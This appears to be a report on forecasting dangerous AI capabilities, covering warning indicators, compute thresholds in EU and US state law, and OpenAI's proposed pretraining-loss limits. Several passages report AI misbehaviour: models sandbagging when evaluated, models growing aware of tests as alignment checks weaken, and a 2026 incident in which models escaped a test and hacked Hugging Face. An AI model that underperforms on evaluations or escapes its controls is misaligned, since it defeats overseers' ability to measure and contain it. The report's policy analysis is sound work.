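# Early Warning and Reliability in Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities

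## What makes a warning useful: lead time and reliability

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable severe harm. The standard example is helping a person with little training make a biological weapon, and another is breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. Forecasters try to predict such capabilities before AI systems gain them. The signs they watch range from the computing power a company plans to use for a new model, which the company knows before training starts, to reports of real attacks.

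Early warning matters because protective measures take time. A company that expects its next model to be usefor making weapons has to build and test filters for hazardous requests and secure the model against theft. A government may need to pass a new law or stockpile more vaccines. Early warning also matters because some steps are irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that a model can't be recalled once its developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

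Some AI companies now name in advance the capabilities that would worry them most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A company can therefore go ahead if its safeguards are ready, so much of a warning's value lies in the time it gives to prepare them. In practice, developers have acted on uncertain evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

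### How developers build and measure a language model

Most of the systems at issue are language models, or agents built on them. A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which its developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the developers adjust the numbers to make the right continuation more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a reward makes the behavior that led to good results more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly.

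Bengio and colleagues find that a growing share of recent progress comes from training after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. This is a problem for forecasters because their longest-established tools describe pretraining.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers held out of training, so lower is better. It is the average, over every word in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1.

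A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss, or sometimes a test score, to compute, model size or data. A common form is L = E + A·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, A and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. E is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the rest by the same factor.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to get a model's best performance. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that testers have not yet elicited it.

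### From planned compute to real incidents

The signals form a rough sequence, and each one settles a question that the signal before it left open. The price is time.

Planned compute gives the earliest warning. A developer has to reserve chips and electricity before training begins, so the lead time includes the whole training run. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but the amount of compute doesn't indicate which capabilities a model will have, such as skill in virology. A given amount of compute also produces more capable models as methods improve. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year.

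Developers can measure pretraining loss during the run and use it to check whether the compute was well spent, since a botched run can use a lot of compute for little gain. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a small improvement could come from almost any of them.

General test scores show whether better prediction has turned into usable skill. Some groups combine many benchmarks into one capability index. Epoch AI, a research organization, maintains such an index and extends its trend line to get what it calls a "naive forecast." Scores can be unreliable because test questions leak into training data and multiple-choice formats let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. A general score also doesn't show whether the model can do the particular thing that people fear.

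Evaluators can test a model for a hazardous skill, such as planning a laboratory procedure or attacking a simulated company network. By then the model has been trained and may be weeks from release. The result is still uncertain because the test may be unrealistic or the evaluators may fail to elicit the model's full ability. The model may also perform below its ability when under evaluation, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging and which has occurred in experiments.

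*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes moving such tests earlier by testing for "precursory capabilities", the skills that a dangerous capability requires, arranged in a causal chain from basic abilities toward catastrophic ones. If a skill really is indispensable, a model without it cannot have the full capability, but a model with it may not have the full capability either. Warnings based on these skills should therefore miss very little but raise many false alarms. The list of skills may be incomplete, however, because a model might reach the same end by a route that nobody anticipated.

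An uplift trial tests whether people gain anything from using a model. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, novices carry out a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and the researchers measure how much access raises the success rate. The trial therefore shows whether the model helps people who may misread its instructions or make mistakes in the lab, which its test scores leave in doubt. But recruiting people and running laboratory work is slow, and the developer may well have replaced the model before the results are in.

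Real incidents are the last signal, and they give the first victims no lead time. They resolve most of the uncertainty, though how much the AI contributed can remain hard to establish.

The sequence describes one model at a time. An incident or an alarming trial that comes late for the leading company's model can still give early warning to developers a few months behind.

### Lead time, response time and the two kinds of error

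Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the capability it warns of. Response time is the time needed to put a protective measure in place after deciding to act. A warning is actionable only if the lead time exceeds the response time, so whether it comes early enough depends on who is supposed to use it. Six months' notice is plenty for a company that can switch on a tested filter in a week, but nearly useless to a legislature. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

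A warning can be wrong as well as late. A false alarm is a warning after which the capability does not appear within a stated period. The period is needed because a warning without a deadline can never be shown to be wrong. A miss is a capability that appears without a warning.

How often an alarm is right depends on more than the quality of the indicator. It also depends on how rare the event is, and intuition tends to go astray here. Suppose that of 100 model generations, 5 bring some dangerous capability. An early indicator catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly fires on 20% of the other 95. It fires correctly 4 times and wrongly 19 times, which makes 23 alarms, of which about one in six is right. A late indicator catches 95% and wrongly fires on only 2%. It fires about 6.7 times and is right about 4.8 times. (The fractions are averages over many such sets of 100.)

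| Indicator | Alarms | Correct | False | Missed, of 5 | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 23 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 17% |
| Late | 6.7 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 71% |
| Late, run only after an early alarm | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 91% |

The early indicator has a false-alarm rate of only 20%, but 83% of its alarms are false. The first figure is the share of harmless generations that set off an alarm, and the second is the share of alarms that harmless generations set off. With base rate p, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are correct is ph / (ph + (1 − p)f). If 20 generations in 100 brought the capability, the same indicator would give 16 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so half its alarms would be correct. An indicator's alarms can therefore become more trustworthy just because the danger has become more common.

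The absence of a warning is also informative. The early indicator gives no warning for 77 generations, and only one of them brings the capability, so the chance falls from 5% to about 1.3% when there is no warning.

If the early indicator gives a year's notice, the late one gives a month, and the safeguard takes three months to build, all of the late indicator's correct warnings arrive too late. The early indicator gives four usable warnings but also leads to 19 unnecessary responses. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how burdensome a response is and how much harm a miss would cause.

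The table's last row shows a compromise in which an early alarm triggers preparation and the careful test, and only the careful test triggers the drastic measure. That row's arithmetic assumes that the two indicators err independently, but they probably would not, because a model that is unusually good at tests could set off both.

Figures like these are a reason to be cautious about responding automatically to early signs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, proposes indicators for decision-makers to track but advises against treating them as "trip wires." It describes them as useful for organizing continuing assessment and for giving people a shared vocabulary. That advice suits an indicator that is wrong five times in six, but it suits a late and accurate one less well, because further assessment may use up all the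 time left to respond.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The conflict between knowing enough and acting soon enough is older than modern AI. The British scholar David Collingridge gave it its best-known form in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains, people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow." Collingridge's example was the automobile. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen leaded gasoline or smog as social problems. When the problems were obvious decades later, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things as well.

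Collingridge's account implies that waiting uses up lead time and also lengthens response time, because the technology becomes entrenched.

Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, the "evidence dilemma." AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear. Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The main problem with waiting here is the harm that happens in the meantime, whereas Collingridge worried about losing the power to change course.

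The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, restates the evidence dilemma more starkly, saying that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make the decisions that depend on it. The panel's support is not quite independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

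Either dilemma would make early warning hopeless if taken literally, but Croy explains that Collingridge's should not be, because prediction comes in degrees. Someone planning for electric cars in 1990 could not foresee everything, but could foresee far more than anyone could about the automobile in 1908. Collingridge's own remedy was to favor decisions that are quick and cheap to reverse. Croy replies that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. This objection is a good one, and it also applies to AI safeguards that a company builds before it needs them. They shorten the response time, but deciding which ones to build still requires some forecast.

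Past experience is also evidence against the strict version. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews several decades of pollution, aviation and nuclear power regulation and finds the tension real but often manageable. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, because the chemistry of an exhaust gas does not depend on whether the engine is new. They also did well where engineers could build redundant protection into a small number of facilities under competent operators.

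AI fits these patterns unevenly. Specialists already know many of the steps in making a biological weapon, so they know roughly what to test for. But the article's list of hard cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities," a fair description of a general-purpose language model.

Earlier warnings thus tend to be less reliable, but they don't have to be. For any single indicator, lowering the alarm threshold makes the alarm come sooner but also makes it wrong more often. A better indicator can give warnings that are both earlier and more reliable. To test whether an indicator is better in this way, researchers need to set a limit on false alarms and compare indicators' lead times under that limit. They also need to include cases in which the capability never arrives.

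*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests warning signals in small neural networks that show "grokking," in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to get new ones right. (Whether large models gain abilities this suddenly is disputed.) Across 466 training runs, alarms that relied on a single signal failed on runs that looked similar but never gained the ability. The features that kept false alarms low stopped working when the researchers changed the training conditions. A precursor of the internal circuit behind the ability did give early warning, and it raised no false alarms in 18 runs where the researchers had deliberately blocked the capability. But these networks are far simpler than a language model, and 18 runs is a small sample. An indicator with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would still raise no false alarms in 18 such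 runs about one time in twenty.

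## Training compute as a legal trigger

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI models get extra oversight. Each law sets a threshold for the number of operations used in training, and a developer whose model exceeds it takes on certain duties. Exceeding the threshold is a trigger, meaning a stated observation that obliges someone to take a stated action.

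Compute suits this role because a developer can calculate it before training and an inspector can check it from the hardware, both without testing what the model can do. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (adjustable number) per token (word fragment) of training text, so a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens needs about 10^26 operations. An inspector might find that the developer has 25,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and runs them at 40% of capacity. Together, the chips do 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days.

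Compute also tracks general ability, at least among models built in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by about 0.39 points on average, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

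### Where the lines are and what happens above them

| Rule | Line, in operations | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force; these duties began in August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the government about training plans, safeguards and safety test results |
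| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities," which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

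President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." Companies had to share the results of red-team exercises, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order never required any specific test. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

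SB 53 reuses the order's wording. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains that the compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The law can also apply before training reaches the threshold. The definition of a frontier developer on the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes a company that has only "initiated the training" of a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold.

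These duties are fairly light. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. They have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the National Law Review summarizes as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The revenue test is meant to limit the burden on small companies and is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a $100 million version of this test as a way to spare startups. Companies that exceed only the compute threshold still have to publish a shorter report.

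New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois has also passed a law of this type, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

None of these rules halts a training run for crossing the compute threshold. The EU's rules come closest, since they require testing and risk reduction. After a false alarm, a developer therefore has to complete some paperwork and perhaps run some tests that it would probably have done anyway.

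The drawback of light duties became clear in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Two months later, the Governor of California's office announced next steps toward mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is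 getting even stronger*, 2026).

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

To estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, Ho and colleagues wrote capability as C = k·ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from the Llama models, because Meta used the same methods at several sizes within each generation, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, so the compute needed is divided by roughly six.

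At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. An ability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. A model with that ability would then fall below even the EU's threshold.

The estimate is very uncertain. It rests on a value of k from only twelve models, and the full range runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year. The example is quite sensitive to this:

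| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time to fall tenfold | Needed after two years for what took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the range that Bengio and colleagues cite | 40 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, using only Llama 3.1 | 9 months | 2.5 × 10^23 |

In the slowest case, the model would still be above the EU's threshold after two years, though well below California's. Ho and colleagues distrust the fastest figure because they can't explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little from extra compute.

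The calculation also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses the many innovations that help large runs more. It gives an example, with invented numbers, of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. If much progress is of this kind, developers with little compute will catch up more slowly than the central estimate implies. The legal threshold would still go out of date, but more slowly.

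### Claude models under 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it often needs less compute than outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of its Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform*, by the forum user backslashN (2026), quotes a further remark that many "used considerably less" and notes Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes training after pretraining. Anthropic's count therefore seems close to the one SB 53 requires.

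Those models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the compute threshold. But the law requires a report only for each new frontier model, so a company can release a leading model below the threshold without having to publish one.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN argues that the largest Claude models may well have used more. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Claude Mythos took about 10^27, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. That guess and the claim about "most" models could both be right, though Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Compute is easy to check for someone who can inspect a company's records, but outsiders who infer it from chip purchases can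 easily be wrong by a factor of several.

Operations are also a slightly inconsistent unit, because the American laws count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, and chips do more operations per second at lower numerical precision. Training in 8-bit on the same chips for the same time could therefore count as about twice as many operations, without a comparable gain in the model's ability.

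### Computing at the time of use, and narrow models

What a model can do also depends on how much computing it does when someone uses it, which none of these laws counts. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and the user can tell which one worked by running it. Training compute is the same whether the model makes one attempt or 100, and a customer may be the one who pays for the 100 attempts, months after the developer filed its paperwork. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cautions that the amount of training compute that a given amount of computing during use can replace may differ from task to task, so lawmakers can't fix this by adding a standard allowance to the training total.

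A model trained only on viral genomes could be hazardous with far less compute than a chatbot needs, since it has a much narrower range of material to learn. Executive Order 14110 therefore set a second threshold, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold ended when the order was revoked. The newer laws don't replace it and are narrower in one respect, since SB 53 covers only models trained on a broad data set. A purely biological model would fall outside it even at 10^27 operations. The EU's threshold likewise applies only to general-purpose models.

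Newsom raised a version of this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26-operation threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede that compute is a crude measure of danger, but argue that it only needs to identify which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an "initial filter", where crossing the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results guide any stronger measures. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* says the main reason to use compute is that it can easily, "albeit imperfectly, pre-identify" systems of concern. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB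 53, also describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use in future policy.

Using compute to decide which models must be tested is a good answer to the complaint that compute doesn't show which abilities a model has, since the tests do that. It also justifies a fairly low threshold, because unnecessary paperwork does much less harm than a missed danger. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because the law wouldn't require tests for them.

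Defenders of compute thresholds also have a partial reply to this. New abilities have tended to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so catching the first dangerous model gives warning of later ones that need less. But this works only while the threshold is below the compute used for the leading models. The EU's threshold probably still is, but if some Claude models that advanced the frontier took under 10^26 operations, the American one no longer reliably is.

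### Moving the line or adding other tests

Both the EU and California expected to revise their definitions. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without new legislation, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to state lawmakers. The State of California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for the department's first recommendations. That is 15 months after Newsom signed the law, which is about the central estimate of the time for a tenfold fall in compute requirements.

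Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what the law is for. Orrick expects more and more models to pass 10^26 as investment grows, which would bring in companies the law was not designed for. If the law is meant to cover only a handful of leading companies, the threshold needs to rise with their spending. The efficiency figures support lowering it if the aim is to catch a particular dangerous ability, because training a model with that ability takes less compute over time.

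A compute threshold that started at 10^26 FLOPs and fell sixfold a year would be below 10^23 after four years. It would then cover a great many models, most of them harmless. Even a threshold of 10^25 is contentious in the United States. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the former White House adviser's objection that a federal cutoff at that level would burden smaller developers and favor the richest laboratories.

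One alternative is to count effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by an estimate of how much methods have improved. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some companies have used it in their safety policies, which called for new tests whenever it had grown twofold (OpenAI), fourfold (Anthropic) or sixfold (Google DeepMind). Effective compute tracks ability more closely than a raw count of operations. But the adjustment depends on trade secrets and the developer's own experiments, so a regulator would lose much of what made compute attractive.

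Hastings-Woodhouse proposes combining triggers for a government-run AI project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability from a list drawn up in advance, so an ability that appeared without extra compute could still trigger a report. Public law could combine criteria in the same way, and the EU partly does through the Commission's power to add models that fall below its compute threshold. The Institute for Law and AI, commenting on a California policy report, endorses the idea that different AI policies warrant different tests for deciding whom they cover. Criteria could therefore also vary by danger, for example with a separate compute threshold for biological models.

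Regulators could also target companies instead of models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best, with no compute figure, and recommends that auditors examine a developer's practices as a whole, including models it uses only internally. This definition keeps up with progress, but it would give little warning about a single new model, because nobody can compare the model with the best until it exists. It gives more lead time than compute does when applied to a company with a record of leading models, since a regulator can identify the company before it has planned its next training run. The approach would miss a newcomer with no record, so a compute threshold would still be useful there.

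## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on development

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. A threshold based on pretraining loss would not have this problem, since better methods also lower the loss. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on such limits and stop at each one until they can better understand and monitor their models.

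Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence of a simpler program trained to predict an enormous body of text. If that is right, the main thing to track is progress in prediction. OpenAI therefore published the log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) of its models since GPT-3.5, a figure that companies usually keep secret. Pachocki acknowledges that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

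### What log-perplexity measures

OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out sample of code from its own codebase. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token.

Suppose the text is the line `total = price * quantity` and the model has already seen `total`. Three imaginary models might give the remaining tokens these probabilities:

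| Next token | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `=` | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| `price` | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| `*` | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| `quantity` | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

For Model A, the sum is 0.11 + 2.30 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 3.32, an average of 0.83 per token. Model B is better than Model A at predicting which number the programmer wants to multiply, which requires some understanding of what the code is for. Model C differs from Model A only in being certain about a punctuation mark. Models B and C get the same score because doubling the probability of any one token lowers the sum by ln 2, or 0.69.

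Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, shows that a model's predictions can be used to compress text, and that text the model predicts better takes fewer bits. Dividing log-perplexity by ln 2 gives the average number of bits the compressed text needs per token. This is why Pachocki treats "predictor" and "compressor" as the same thing.

Raschka points out that pretraining loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well the two correlate. A model can have a fairly low loss and still fail. For example, if it gives each correct token a probability of 0.45 and some wrong token 0.5, its loss is 0.80, but its first guess is always wrong.

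### The proposal for common limits

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a short summary of Pachocki's figures, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Extrapolating from these figures, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

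That range includes ln 2, the loss at which a model needs one bit per token and gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of one half. The arithmetic gives no reason to think this point is special for capabilities. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a forum post written the same day, Pachocki admits to not knowing which capabilities will arise there and warns that today's tests may not cover them. Pachocki also expects that, as loss falls, the main methods of checking a model's alignment will get worse and models will become more aware of being tested.

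Under the proposal, developers should have shared norms by the time anyone first uses models in this range, both for evaluating the models and for attacking the safety case (the developer's argument that the model is safe enough to use). Developers should also commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," and not cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

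A common limit is meant to address short lead times by pausing development until the response is ready, however long that takes. The difficulty is then ending the pause. Developing a new monitoring method is a research problem with no set completion date, and the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

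### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Two days later METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fits two straight lines to the losses, joined at the point that best matched the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model that also appears on the chart. METR later gave the ratio as between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

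For anyone hoping to use loss as a warning, the slope matters a great deal. This is how long it would take to get from 0.76, the level of the mathematics model, to the range that Pachocki is worried about:

| Yearly fall in loss | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.088 (four times as fast) | 8 months | 11 months |
| 0.156 (METR's original fit) | 5 months | 6 months |
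| 0.22 (ten times as fast) | 3 months | 4 months |

Someone who made this forecast with the old slope would have expected to have years to prepare. If the new slope continues, there are months to prepare, and whether it continues depends on what caused the bend.

One possibility is that research has become faster, perhaps because AI now does some of it. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably continue to. If so, the slope should hold or get steeper. METR's study inside Anthropic addresses the speed of research more directly than a loss curve can.

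Another possibility is that OpenAI built up a backlog of pretraining improvements and then used many of them at once, which would make loss drop steeply for a while and level off when the backlog ran out. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Raschka likewise recalls that most attention in 2025 went to reinforcement learning. He would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the drop came from larger training runs.

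The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. He also mentions that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it can't have caused the bend in 2026, but it could have made the earlier part of the curve look too flat. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then equal about 0.86 (0.904 × 0.95) on GPT-4's scale, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. The drop in 2026 would still be steep, but the contrast with earlier years would be smaller.

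### Comparing companies

Tokenizers are a bigger problem when companies that use different ones share a limit. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If one company's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 300, the first model scores 0.80, while the second scores 0.67 and has already passed the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal yet. Davidmanheim still objects that a company that sincerely wants a common rule shouldn't leave its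 competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

Measuring loss per character doesn't make companies' results comparable if each company uses different test text. A model trained on code similar to OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code more easily. A common limit would need a common test set, which someone would have to keep secret from the companies subject to the limit.

### Gaming the number and saving up progress

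On December 2, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three members of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, assessed a simple version of the idea, in which companies train no models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development.

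They list four difficulties that Pachocki himself had named: comparing loss across companies, the lack of a link to evaluations that anyone could act on, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown minimum possible loss. They do not think comparison is a serious obstacle, because a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They are more worried about gaming.

A limit on loss would give companies a reason to make their scores look worse, the reverse of their usual incentive, and this is easy to do. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but a company could make a subtler change. If a model with a true loss of 0.69 gave one token in every hundred a probability of about 1 in 22,000, those tokens would have a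 loss of about 10 each. The average would be 0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 10, or 0.78, and the model would appear less advanced than the one that produced the mathematics results.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and give the model some extra training to bring out hidden ability. That would catch deliberate tampering, but auditors would find it harder to judge a company that switched to a different training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, for what might be good technical reasons. Davidmanheim accepts that a company could easily sabotage its score on a known data set, but thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives.

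The other main objection is that a limit on training runs lets researchers keep finding better methods. Unused methods would accumulate, and a thief, or a company that broke the agreement, could use them all at once. Stein-Perlman considers this a fundamental flaw and prefers caps on compute or delays before deployment. Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI creates a similar build-up. They think the pause is still worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained. They would support a version much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of better methods.

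### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 by publishing his own company's loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The latest of these models, from November 2026, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Anthropic's best released model.

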